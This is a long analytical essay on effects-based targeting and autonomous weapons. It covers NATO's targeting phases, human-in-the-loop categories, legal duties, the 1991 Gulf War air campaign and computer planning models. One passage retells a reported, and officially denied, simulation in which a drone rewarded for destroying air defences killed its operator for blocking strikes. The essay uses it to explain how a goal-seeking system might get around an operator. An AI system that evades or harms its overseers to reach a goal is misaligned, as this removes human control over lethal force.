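# Military AI that chooses and strikes targets for their effects without human approval

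## How a target is chosen and where a person decides

Effects-based targeting means choosing targets for the effect that attacking them should have on the enemy, such as leaving its air force unable to find opponents, rather than for how much the attack destroys. US planners made the approach famous in the 1991 Gulf War. An autonomous weapon, once someone switches it on, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. A newer idea is to combine the two, so that software would work out which targets will produce a desired effect and then strike them without human approval.

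A commander who wants to disable enemy air defences before sending in aircraft can order software to "hit this radar" or to "shut down this air defence network". With the first order, the commander has chosen the target, and the software only has to get a missile there. With the second, the commander has chosen only an outcome, and the software chooses the targets. The network has radars, missile launchers, command posts, links between them and an electricity supply, and losing any one of several parts might be enough to shut it down. The software could bomb a radar, jam it, cut a cable, or knock out a power station that also serves a hospital, so its choice of target also determines who else gets hurt.

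How much has passed depends on what people normally do between an order of the second kind and an order of the first, and in a Western military they do a lot.

### From an objective to a strike

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher in Amsterdam, sat in on targeting courses and exercises and talked with more than fifty practitioners for *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), an article in the Naval War College Review. The article follows the six phases of NATO's targeting doctrine, which overlap and feed back into one another. Other militaries count the phases differently, but the work is much the same.

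Target selection starts with politicians. Before the targeting cycle begins, and before any officer has looked at a particular building, the North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member states sit, decides to intervene, sets the aims and approves "target sets". These are broad classes such as air defences, supply depots or military leadership.

In phase one, the force commander turns political aims into military objectives and tasks, such as shutting down an air defence network, and sets limits on civilian harm. Software has little part in this so far. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes AI support for setting such high-level goals as more an aspiration than a reality, but adds that wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.

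Most of the choosing happens in phase two, target development. Analysts study the enemy system as a whole to learn which parts depend on which, and where a failure would spread. This "target system analysis" can take many months, and Ekelhof says it should preferably start in peacetime. She gives the example of an oil refinery, where a bomb on the wrong point may start a fire that endangers people nearby and wreck the plant for good. Planners therefore need somebody who knows refineries, and perhaps somebody who knows how to disable one without explosives. Other staff then check that the intelligence is right and that the target does what the analysts think it does. They ask whether attacking it would serve the objective, whether the attack would be lawful, whether the place is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would follow from leaving it alone. Targets that pass these checks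 go to a board with legal and political advisers and national representatives, where the commander approves each one, rejects it or sets it aside.

An effects-seeking machine would have to do this analysis itself. In 2018 Ekelhof found no military technology in use that could do it, but she thought the Pentagon, which had just begun using AI to sort drone video, was likely to try automating it next. She also reported that AI was expected to run hundreds or even millions of simulated attacks on a network to compare their effects. Software has since come into use in the later part of the phase. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports of systems that nominate and rank targets.

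In phase three, planners match weapons to targets. They work out what type and number of weapons would produce the desired effect, and estimate the civilian damage. Computers have long helped with this work. NATO members use one program to calculate how effective a weapon will be and another, called DCiDE, to estimate collateral damage. The commander still judges whether the estimated harm is acceptable.

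In phase four, the commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, sea or special forces. An order such as "Hit this radar" comes at this late stage of the cycle. In phase five, the assigned unit plans the mission in more detail and carries it out in a shorter sequence: find the target, fix its position, track it, target it, engage it and assess the result. Software can do any of these steps, and most people who hear "autonomous weapon" picture a weapon that does them without a person.

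Phase six is to assess whether the attack worked, and effects are much harder to assess than damage. Ekelhof describes a strike on an airfield that forms part of a wider attack on a country's air defences, ultimately meant to make the regime look unable to protect its people. Anyone can count the wrecked aircraft in a photograph, but a change in public attitude may not show until people behave differently, and even then it is extremely difficult to measure. Software told to pursue an effect would need some signal that it had succeeded, and the signals that are easy to detect can mislead. For example, a radar may go silent because it was destroyed or because its crew switched it off to save it.

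All this describes deliberate targeting, in which planners know the targets in advance. When a target turns up too late for that, such as a missile launcher on a truck, militaries use dynamic targeting, which Ekelhof describes as the same steps compressed in time. People still have to identify the launcher, check the law, pick a weapon and approve the strike, but they have less time to question the intelligence or wait for more. This makes software attractive. She describes a US intelligence project that aimed to teach a program what "normal" looks like, so that it could alert analysts when a mobile launcher moved from a harmless posture to a threatening one. Planned campaigns face this pressure too. In the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State, NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks, and forces that run out can only react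 to targets as they appear.

### Removing the person early

If people choose a target over five phases, an army can lose human choice in any of them, not only at the final approval, which is the most visible. Ekelhof reports an estimate from inside the Pentagon that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work, done before anyone handles a weapon. A program that sifts the video determines which scenes a person sees. A program that labels a figure "combatant" or a movement "hostile intent" has done much of the selecting. A commander who then approves every strike may still have chosen very little. Ekelhof concludes that governments should worry about autonomous targeting as a whole, and that a debate focused on the weapon leaves out most of the problem.

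She does not think software in the chain necessarily weakens control. It might give commanders a better picture than overworked analysts can, and people already make plenty of mistakes in this process. That seems fair, but the last approval comes closest in time to the explosion, so whoever gives it can account for changes since the earlier ones. An analyst who cleared a building on Monday cannot know that families moved back in on Thursday. Unless someone checks again, the care taken earlier will not protect them.

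### Weapons, advisers and loops

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An old example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them since the early 1990s. It needs no modern AI and does no effects-based reasoning. As Blanchard and Bruun explain, people decide in advance on a general type of target, in this case emitting radars, and the weapon turns that decision into particular attacks.

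A decision-support system leaves the strike to a person. It may describe a situation, predict what the enemy will do, or recommend an action, including a target. The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known example. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 people in an Army corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

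If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks the civilian, whereas a decision-support system's mistake leads to an attack only if a person accepts it. Yet one machine can belong to both categories. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun argue that operators who approve a support system's recommendations without scrutiny are using it as a de facto autonomous weapon. Operators may do this because of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, or because the recommendations arrive too fast to assess.

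People in this field usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of decisions.

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each strike. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call.
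- **On the loop:** the weapon selects and fires, and a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, works this way when its crew supervises it in automatic mode.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon selects and fires with no human input at all, as the Harpy does after launch.

There is no sharp line between the last two. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), places Phalanx out of the loop because a sailor is so much worse than the machine at following the engagement and reacting. On that view, an off switch that nobody could reach in time does not count as supervision. The Pentagon avoids the argument by counting weapons with a human supervisor as autonomous too, as the definition in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* shows. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) sets out to correct the common belief that US policy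 requires a person in the loop. The policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition.

The Pentagon also has a semi-autonomous class, for weapons that engage only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its examples of groups are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security asks whether drones may hunt for each tank if the formation scatters before they arrive. The air defence network is a harder case. If an operator could select "this network" as a group, a weapon that chose freely among its radars, launchers and command posts would count as semi-autonomous, and a person would formally have picked the target.

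### What the law asks, and of whom

Three duties in the law of armed conflict govern every attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions oblige them to take all feasible care to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they believed.

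Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines which objects count as military objectives. An object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The radar easily meets both conditions. The power station meets them only if the network draws on it and cutting the supply would help now, which it may not if the radars have generators. Even then, the rule of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to the hospital against the military advantage.

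Software that reasons about effects might handle the second part of the test well, because that part concerns effects. But the first part requires that a target contribute to military action. Burning down a city's bakeries might hasten a surrender, but bakeries that feed only civilians make no such contribution, and the law protects them however useful the result. A program that ranked targets by effect alone would have no basis for excluding them.

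These duties apply at several stages of NATO's targeting cycle. Staff apply distinction when they clear the target list, estimate civilian damage when they choose weapons, and take precautions when they plan the mission. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) write in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that the duties bind "those who plan, decide and carry out an attack". They add that referring to a single "user" is a simplification, since intelligence officers, lawyers, commanders and operators each decide something. With an autonomous weapon, all of these people must make their legal judgements before it is switched on, and the longer it operates or the busier its surroundings, the more likely those judgements are to be out of date. This worry led to the demand for "meaningful human control".

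The law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where in the process a military may use AI, CNN reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance to senators that "humans make decisions" could therefore describe many arrangements, including some in which humans decide very little.

### Two ways to bypass a decision-maker

People who warn that AI will "bypass" human decision-makers may mean that designers or commanders will leave the person out. They might build a weapon that needs no approval, set a Patriot air-defense system to fire automatically, or set a pace so fast that approval becomes a formality. In these cases the machine does what its owners intended, and they can reverse the choice by changing the design, the orders or the rules.

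In the second, the person still has the authority to refuse a strike, but the system acts against that person. Kayser and Pletsch retell the story that made this fear famous. The US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations described a simulation in which a drone was rewarded for destroying air defences and killed its operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. The Air Force denied that any such test had taken place, so the story isn't evidence of how a real weapon behaves. It does show why it matters whether an order names a target or an effect. If the order is "hit this radar" and the operator refuses, the task is over. But when the order is "shut down this network", refusing a strike rules out only one target. The goal remains, so a system built to reach it may look for another way, which could include getting around the operator.

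## 1990–1991: Choosing targets for their effects in the Gulf War

In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a few US Air Force officers took on the task of stopping Iraq's air defences from working so that ordinary aircraft could get through. The task was much like the order "shut down this air defence network", and the officers could choose which parts to hit. Colonel John Warden, a planner at the Pentagon, supplied the theory. David Deptula, who had worked for him, turned it into daily attack plans for the air campaign that began on 17 January 1991. Their approach later became known as effects-based operations (EBO).

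### The enemy as a system

In *The Enemy as a System*, Warden (1995) tells planners to begin with whatever keeps the enemy country running and to come to its army last. He describes any organised enemy as five concentric rings. From the centre outwards, they are leadership, "organic essentials" such as electricity and oil, infrastructure such as roads and factories, the population, and the armed forces. Each ring is made up of smaller systems with the same five-part structure. An electricity grid, for example, has its own control centre, fuel supply, transmission lines, workers and repair crews.

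In Warden's view, the inner rings matter most, and they also have fewer parts. A state may have one or two leaders and a few dozen essential facilities, but many roads and millions of people. He puts armies in the outermost ring because they exist only to protect their own side's inner rings or to threaten the enemy's.

Warden is confident that this would work because he treats the outcome of a war as the enemy's physical strength multiplied by its morale. Driving physical strength close to zero therefore brings the result close to zero, however high the enemy's morale. He would attack the physical side because he thinks it is "in theory, perfectly knowable and predictable", while people are not. But he also writes that every attack is aimed at the minds of the enemy's commanders or at the system as a whole. If the goal is to make leaders give in, the planner must still predict how people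 will react. Warden's other approach, which he calls strategic paralysis, avoids this by making it physically impossible for them to resist.

To paralyse a state, an attacker has to hit its vital targets quickly. Warden estimated that a state has a few hundred of them, each with about ten points to aim at. An attacker who hits one or two targets a day gives the enemy time to repair the damage and move its defences, but the enemy cannot repair everything at once. Deptula (2001), in *Effects-Based Operations*, compares sequential and simultaneous attacks to series and parallel circuits. In a series circuit, current has to pass through each light bulb to reach the next. Older air campaigns worked in the same way, with bombers attacking the radars to get at the control centres, then the airfields and missile sites, and only then their main targets. In a parallel circuit, current reaches every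 bulb at the same time. A "parallel attack" likewise strikes leadership, electricity, transport, communications and armed forces together.

Earlier air forces would have liked to choose targets for their effects but could not. By Deptula's figures, B-17 bombers in the Second World War needed about 9,000 bombs to be reasonably sure of hitting one small bunker, and by Vietnam most of the aircraft in a raid were there to protect the few that carried bombs. Guided bombs solved the accuracy problem, and stealth aircraft, which radar struggles to detect, reduced the need for escorts.

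### Two bunkers and sixteen aircraft

The first plan still followed the older approach of destroying each target. Intelligence officers told the planners that two sector operations centres ran Iraq's air defences, one in Baghdad and one at Tallil air base in the south. Each had two underground bunkers. Weapons experts calculated that destroying each centre would take eight F-117 stealth aircraft, dropping bomb after bomb on the same spot to dig down. The planners had 16 F-117s, so these two targets would have used all of them.

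The target list then grew. In his 2021 speech *Planning and Executing the Desert Storm Air Campaign*, Deptula recalls reading a detailed report on the Iraqi network. Iraq had four sector centres, each with three to five interceptor centres under it that could take over if it failed. Striking the four sector centres alone, at eight aircraft each, would have taken 32 F-117s, twice as many as he had.

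Back in Riyadh, Deptula imagined a 2,000-pound bomb exploding at the far end of the building where he and his colleagues worked. They would probably survive but leave the building, and the Iraqi crews would presumably do the same. That was enough, because the sector centres only had to stop working while the non-stealthy aircraft came through. The commander of the F-117s told him that 34 of 35 live drops had been direct hits. By 6 September the plan assigned no more than two aircraft loads to any sector centre. The plan for the first 24 hours of the war grew to 42 F-117 sorties making 76 "target attacks".

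Deptula notes that this was just over two and a half times the original number of sorties against 38 times as many targets. In the speech he presents that as the difference between planning for destruction and planning for effects, but the change in planning explains only part of the increase. An F-117 carries two bombs, so the original 16 aircraft could in principle have made 32 single-bomb attacks instead of two, a sixteenfold gain from changing the aim alone. The rest came from flying more sorties, and none of it would have been possible without stealth and accurate bombs. A "target attack" was a line in the plan, so the figure of 76 does not show how many bombs hit, or even how many different places the aircraft were sent to, although Deptula later spoke of 76 separate targets.

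The hits matter because the new plan left little room for misses. An attack by eight aircraft on a bunker can succeed even if one or two miss, but an attack with a single bomb fails if that bomb misses. The Independent compared the manufacturer's claims for the F-117 with findings by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The GAO put the chance of a hit on a scheduled F-117 mission at between 41 and 60 percent. At that rate, 76 planned attacks would have produced roughly 31 to 46 hits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* called the GAO's conclusions about as bad as military advice gets, and complained that they made stealth aircraft and guided bombs look no better than older, cheaper weapons.

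Iraq's air defences collapsed quickly, and the coalition lost few aircraft. Either disabling the network took fewer hits than the plan allowed for, or other attacks made up the difference. The coalition also used jamming aircraft, decoy drones and anti-radar missiles against the network that night, so it is hard to say how much the bombs on the operations centres achieved by themselves.

### Looking at the system instead of the target

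On 15 February 1991, a month into the campaign, Deptula's planning cell received an intelligence report on the attacks against Iraq's electricity. The analysts had a list of 26 targets, each with a required level of damage. Some targets had not reached that level, so the analysts concluded that the objective had not been met. But Baghdad had no power, and the grid in the rest of the country was hardly better off. The planners knew this and had already cut their strikes to the few needed to keep it that way. Some Iraqi managers had switched off their own plants to avoid being bombed, and those plants would have counted as failures if judged by damage alone.

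Damage reports on the air defence centres had the same flaw. A bomb that penetrates a bunker may leave only a small hole in the roof, so an analyst judging from a photograph would rate the bunker as fully working. Deptula instead had an officer from the Electronic Security Command tell him every day which centres were transmitting. He sent an F-117 that night to any that were, and left the silent ones alone.

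Under this approach, a target's value depends on whether planners have correctly predicted the effect of striking it. If the radars turn out to have generators, even a perfect hit on their power station will not shut them down. Planners also have to judge success by whether the grid is down, not by whether a particular station was destroyed.

The planner must still decide which system to watch. Griffith, an American officer who wrote a history of attacks on power grids, was held prisoner by Iraq in Baghdad from 22 January to 4 March 1991. Judged only by damage to the grid, the bombing of Iraq's power stations was almost a complete success. By his figures, Iraq had 19 generating stations with a capacity of 9,500 megawatts before the war, and the bombing left it with less than 300 megawatts. That took 215 sorties, about 1 percent of the American total.

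The main purpose of the blackout, though, was to paralyse the leadership in Baghdad. Most of the places where Griffith's captors took him were dark. But the military intelligence directorate's underground building had lighting, heating, ventilation and a kitchen, and the power never failed while he was there. At a regional headquarters of the intelligence service, guards ran a generator outside and took him down to his cell in a lift. Griffith cautions that this isn't definitive, and it is one prisoner's experience, but the people in these buildings were the sort the blackout was supposed to disable. An assessment based only on damage to the grid would have missed that the blackout had failed in those two buildings.

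The United States had bombed electrical systems before the Gulf War. In four days in June 1952, American aircraft knocked out 90 percent of North Korea's electricity to push its government towards a truce, but the war went on for another year. In 1967 they destroyed 85 percent of North Vietnam's generating capacity, but the government used some 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations to supply its most important users. Griffith finds that planners made the same two mistakes each time. They knew a lot about how the enemy produced power but very little about what losing it would do, and they assumed the enemy would not adapt.

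Deptula accepts much of this. He writes that intelligence is never complete, that enemies react in unexpected ways, and that planners may therefore have to attack again. This is sensible for a radar network, because planners can monitor whether a centre is transmitting and strike again if it resumes, but it helps less with a government's will to fight. Doubts about how far anyone could predict such effects led US Joint Forces Command to drop EBO in 2008.

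### Whether the inner rings decided the war

Warden expected most states to make concessions once an attacker put enough pressure on their electricity supply. Iraq lost most of its electricity in the first days of the air campaign but stayed in Kuwait. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, the air campaign lasted 43 days, with the main ground campaign taking up only the last 100 hours.

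Air power's supporters point to the 100-hour ground war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and Deptula says coalition troops drove it out of Kuwait so quickly because air attack had already made it ineffective. The evidence for this is good. Many Iraqi units could not move or communicate by then, and some surrendered almost as soon as aircraft appeared. But much of this damage came from weeks of bombing aimed at the troops, their equipment and their supplies, which belong to Warden's outermost ring, the one he would have attacked only if he had to. So the war supports the case for air power more than it supports Warden's five-ring theory. A critic in War on the Rocks argues that the theory did lasting harm by making the Air Force neglect long campaigns against an enemy's supplies and movement, which are slow and unglamorous but have won wars.

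GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) concluded that air power achieved many but not all of its objectives, and that the war's unusual conditions limit what anyone can learn from it.

*Targeting for Effect* (Steblin 1997), a paper written at the US Air Force's Air War College, argues that the campaign was hardly effects-based, because planners still worked mostly by destroying things, with weapons designed only for destruction. It also argues that the planners' model suits only industrialised enemies. Deptula held a similar view of the weapons. He called the tools of the 1990s crude and thought that an ideal parallel war would use few destructive weapons. Warden thought the model applied more widely, since its rings described a guerrilla movement or a drug cartel as well as a state. He admitted that the rings help less when a whole people rises up against an invader, because each person then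 fights independently.

### What the blackout did to civilians

Warden called direct attacks on civilians morally reprehensible. He also wrote that without electricity, a state struggles to distribute food and life in general becomes "difficult to impossible". Griffith reports that in Iraq, hospitals lost power, water purification broke down, and damaged sewage systems contaminated the water supply.

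Estimates of the deaths vary widely. Griffith cites William Arkin of Greenpeace, who attributed 70,000 deaths to the lack of electricity, and Beth Osborne Daponte of the US Census Bureau, who estimated that 100,000 Iraqis died of disease after the war. Daponte's figure covers disease from all causes, and Iraq was also under sanctions and had just been through an uprising, so the blackout cannot account for all of those deaths. These causes are hard to separate because sanctions made the bomb damage harder to repair.

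Defenders of the approach reply that it spares lives. Deptula argues that controlling an enemy takes less force than destroying it, and that one guided bomb can replace a thousand-bomber raid without the destruction around the target. That is plainly true of damage from blast and fire. He also says that the aim was only to stop electricity production temporarily in certain areas. But Iraq lost about 97 percent of its generating capacity, and the power stations that supply radars also supply waterworks. People who drink dirty water fall ill well after the raid, so a count of bomb damage misses them. Planners who trace the military benefits of cutting power have little excuse for not tracing the harm to civilians too.

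### How far the law follows the chain

The law does not forbid attacking something for its indirect effects, so a power station that feeds an air defence network can be a lawful target. But effects-based planners may also seek effects that give no military advantage. Warden thought that damage to essentials might bring concessions by making it physically impossible to fight, or by making the political and economic consequences at home unbearable. Only the first is a military advantage; the second works through civilian hardship. After interviewing Warden, Griffith wrote that the planners also hoped the blackout would have a psychological impact on Iraqi society. That hope did not make it unlawful to strike a station that served the military, but it could not have justified the strike by itself.

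The United States defines military targets more broadly than most of its allies do. The Pentagon's legal manual includes objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as exports that pay for its weapons. American lawyers cite the Civil War, when Union forces destroyed the cotton that financed the Confederacy. More recently, US aircraft bombed the oil business and cash stores of Islamic State. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many legal scholars reject this reading. Somebody must sell the oil, spend the money on weapons and get those weapons to the front before the oil affects any fighting. If such an indirect link is enough, almost any business that pays taxes becomes a target. The United States answers that an enemy that depends on one commodity for its income may need it as badly as it needs an ammunition factory. That can be true, but the argument sets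 no obvious limit, and software that is good at tracing connections would find a great many such targets.

Proportionality raises the same question about civilian harm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law, quotes the rule, which requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but does not set that requirement for the civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about how remote from an attack a death can be and still count. The article also explains that, under the law, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decide. Planners in January 1991 might have argued that they could not foresee what a blackout would do to a modern country's water supply, but anyone planning to cut a city's power now can draw on Iraq's experience.

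## 2000–2008: Computer models of effects and why US Joint Forces Command dropped them

In the Gulf War, Deptula's planners worked out themselves which parts of Iraq's air defences to bomb. After the war, American researchers tried to computerise this effects-based planning. They wanted a program that would take a list of possible actions and calculate the chance that each combination would produce the effect a commander wanted. Software that chose targets for their effects without human approval would have to make the same calculation.

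*Course of Action Development and Evaluation* (2000) reported that detailed models of air defence systems were readily available, and that planners could use them to estimate how many aircraft a raid would lose or to work out how best to suppress the defences. Nobody had a comparable model of a government deciding whether to give in. Wagenhals and Levis, the two engineers at George Mason University in Virginia who wrote the paper, worked on that harder problem with money from the US Navy and Air Force.

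### How an influence net works

Their tool was the influence net, a diagram of causes and effects with a strength on each link, which analysts had used since 1994. Analysts build a net backwards from the final effect, such as "Red decides against further aggression" (Red is the usual name for the enemy in a war game). They ask which beliefs would lead Red's leaders to that decision, then what would shape those beliefs, and so on until they reach actions their own side can take, such as moving troops or bombing a radar. Each statement in the net is a "node" and is either true or false. Arrows run from causes to effects and may not form a loop, so a later event cannot feed back into an earlier one.

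Experts on the enemy then put two numbers on each arrow, both between −1 and 1. The first, called *h*, is how strongly the cause pushes towards the effect (or against it, if the number is negative) when the cause is true. The second, *g*, is the push when the cause is false. For example, losing its radars might push a government strongly towards a ceasefire, while keeping them might push it mildly away. The experts also give each effect a baseline, which is how likely they think it is before considering any of the causes in the diagram.

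In an ordinary Bayesian network, the standard tool for such problems, someone has to supply a probability for every combination of causes, so an effect with ten causes needs 1,024 probabilities. An influence net needs only two numbers for each arrow and one baseline, or 21 in all, and an algorithm called CAST turns these into the 1,024 probabilities. This makes the work feasible for experts who have little time and no training in probability, but most of the probabilities then come from a formula rather than from anyone's knowledge of the enemy.

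In an invented example, an operations centre has a 0.8 chance of losing its mains power and a 0.5 chance of losing its generators, and will probably go silent if it loses both. The program multiplies the chance of each combination of lost and working supplies by the chance of silence in that case, then adds the results to get the overall chance of silence.

| Mains power | Generators | Chance of this combination | Chance of silence if so | Product |
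|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fail | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Fails | Work | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Works | Fail | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Works | Work | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| | | | **Total** | **0.50** |

The program passes the 0.50 on to the nodes that the centre's silence influences, and repeats the calculation at each node until it reaches the final effect.

The third column assumes that the two failures are independent. If one bomb tends to cause both, they will happen together more often than they would if they were independent. In the extreme case, where the generators fail only when the mains do, the chance of silence is 0.56. The difference is small here, but many effects in a targeting model share a cause, because planners look for targets whose loss will affect many things at once.

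### Adding time

A plain influence net gives one probability of an effect for a set of actions, regardless of their order. Wagenhals and Levis added a delay to each arrow to represent how long a cause takes to have its effect. A leader may learn within a day that a radar has been lost but take weeks to notice that trade has collapsed. They then converted the net into a simulation that recalculates each probability when a change reaches it after the delay. The simulation produces a "probability profile", a graph of how likely an effect is at each moment.

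The profile can show dangers that the final probability alone would not. Wagenhals and Levis (2002), in *Modeling Support of Effects-Based Operations in War Games*, describe a model in which Red has invaded a neighbour and has weapons of mass destruction. The planners have six possible actions, and they want Red to stop fighting, negotiate and leave those weapons unused. With all six actions, the probability that Red uses the weapons falls, rises again, and then drops to a very low level and stays there. An analyst who sees the temporary rise in the profile can test the same actions on different days to find a schedule that avoids it.

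### The Naval War College games

The Naval War College tried the software, CAESAR II/EB, in Global, its large annual war game, in 2000 and 2001. In the 2001 game, a coalition faced Red, a regional power that had occupied a neighbour called Brown and a disputed territory. The planners listed six effects they wanted, including the departure of Red's forces from Brown and safe passage for shipping. The George Mason team built influence nets for these effects with help from experts on Red.

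For the first effect, "Red decides against further aggression", the model initially gave a probability of 0.25. Information operations alone, meant to convince Red that the coalition had the will and the public support to fight, raised it to 0.48. With every action in the plan, including United Nations resolutions and a military build-up, it reached 0.87. The team also ran the information campaign through the timed model, with actions on days 3, 8 and 12, and found that the campaign would not take full effect until day 25. An attraction of this kind of planning is that the team usually tested the non-violent actions first, to see whether the coalition needed force at all.

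During the game, the team heard the commander's most urgent problems at eight in the morning, built a model by eleven and posted the results at half past one. Models made during the planning phase had taken three to five days each. The team had too few people to update those models with news of the war, so they could not track whether Red was moving towards the decision they wanted.

Wagenhals and Levis judged the trial a success, but they admitted it wasn't clear whether the right decision-makers always used the results. Officers had more information than they could handle, and most did not yet ask for this kind of analysis. But direct advice did reach them from the officer who led the cell where the modellers worked.

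The trial also doesn't show whether the 0.87 was right. Wagenhals and Levis do not compare it with what the Red players went on to do, and one game could not have confirmed or refuted it, since an event with a 0.87 chance still fails to happen about one time in eight. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 87 percent of the days when they give an 87 percent chance of rain. Checking a forecast about an invasion of Brown in the same way would require many similar crises with known outcomes, and there haven't been enough of them.

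### Letting the computer search for the plan

In the war games, people chose the actions and the software scored them. In *On Finding Effective Courses of Action in a Complex Situation* (2005), Haider and Levis had the computer choose the actions as well as score them. They write that analysts had until then found good plans mostly by trial and error.

Their small test case has two actions, A and B. The planner can switch each one on or off and set it to any of ten times, which makes 400 possible plans. An evolutionary algorithm starts with ten random plans and scores each by how high it keeps the probability of the wanted effect over the whole period. It then makes new plans by switching an action on or off, changing its time, or swapping parts between two plans. Better plans are more likely to survive, and the cycle repeats 20 times. The four best plans all used both actions, with B at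 time 4, 5 or 6 and A at time 8 or 9.

With two actions and 20 possible dates for each, there are only 400 plans, and a computer can check them all. With ten actions there are about ten trillion, so the program has to search for good plans without checking every one. The search will not always find the best plan, and several plans often score almost the same. Haider and Levis therefore thought the program should offer a handful of good plans to a person, who could weigh things the model left out when choosing among them.

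Which plan counts as best depends on how the score is defined. In the larger example, one plan did better between times 2 and 11, and another did better over the full 25 units of time. If the user wants several effects, they give each a weight and the program adds up the weighted effects. Harm to civilians would count towards the score only if somebody entered it as an effect and gave it a weight, and the search would then trade it against military gain according to the weights. The program also accepts fixed constraints, such as "A must come before B" or "A must not happen". A list of protected sites could be entered this way, but proportionality could not, because it requires a judgement about each attack.

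The larger example concerns an employee who may attack his own organisation from within, rather than air strikes, and the goal is to weaken his resolve. The algorithm sets ten events in the model. The organisation controls four of them, such as reducing the employee's access, but the other six are up to the employee or whoever recruits him. In the top-ranked plan, the employee never becomes discontented with his employer, but a security manager can't decide that. The user can fix an enemy's move as a constraint after it has happened, but until then the program treats the enemy's choices as if they were the planner's own.

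### How small errors change the ranking

Even when a plan contains only the planner's own actions, its score depends on estimated probabilities that nobody can measure closely. In another invented case, bombing a power station has a 0.9 chance of cutting the electricity supply, losing the supply has a 0.8 chance of shutting down the radars, and losing the radars has a 0.5 chance of leading the government to withdraw its army. If nothing else could bring about the withdrawal, the chance that the bombing will do so is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36.

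If the experts were a little too hopeful and each figure should be 0.1 lower, the plan's true chance is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.22. That is more than a third below the original result, even though none of the three estimates was badly wrong. If the experts were too gloomy by the same amount, the true chance is 0.54. A rival plan with a true chance of 0.30 could therefore be better or worse than this one, but the program would rank it second in both cases.

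The same change affects the result most when it is made to the lowest figure. Lowering only the first figure, from 0.9 to 0.8, cuts the result by a ninth, while lowering only the last, from 0.5 to 0.4, cuts it by a fifth. Experts also know least about the last figure, because it concerns a government's state of mind rather than physical equipment such as a transformer.

Comparing more plans makes the problem worse, because the machine becomes more likely to pick a target whose chance of success was overestimated. If a hundred plans all have a true chance of 0.30, and the estimates are off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the top-ranked plan will have a score close to 0.40 because its estimate happened to be the most inflated.

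A human planner who sees 0.36 can ask who came up with the 0.5 behind it, but a machine that attacks whatever ranks first acts on that guess without that check. Designers could make the machine work with ranges and act only when one plan beats the others across the whole range. This would reflect the uncertainty better, but with ranges as wide as 0.22 to 0.54, often no plan would qualify, and the machine would have to hand the decision back to a person.

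In *Course of Action Analysis within an Effects-Based Operational Context*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Senglaub (2001) designed an automated planner for moving an enemy step by step from one condition to another. He warned that combat is chaotic in the mathematical sense, so a small mistake about the current situation can quickly lead to results far from those planned. As one remedy, he discussed stopping at set points to compare new intelligence with the plan's predictions and correct the plan, much as Deptula had done with Iraq's operations centres.

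### Modelling a whole country

US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed ideas for the services to share, was much more ambitious. From late 2000 its staff added two methods to effects-based operations. System-of-systems analysis divided an enemy country into six systems (political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information) and mapped each as nodes and links. Operational net assessment was supposed to use these maps to predict how an action against one node would affect all six systems.

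The command's 2003 primer called operational net assessment "the tool that identifies the correct targets, links, and nodes" and promised that the analysis would force an enemy to "choose only options that we make available". Van Riper (2009), in *EBO: There Was No Baby in the Bathwater*, quotes both lines with disgust. He was a retired Marine general who had fought against effects-based operations for a decade, but the quotations are damaging even without his commentary. Jeffrey Hukill, a retired officer who had taught Air Force doctrine, supported effects-based operations but made much the same complaint. In Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009), he wrote that the command had promised near-perfect "predictive" awareness, which Air Force doctrine had never claimed, and that the Air Force had objected strenuously, though mostly where few people would hear.

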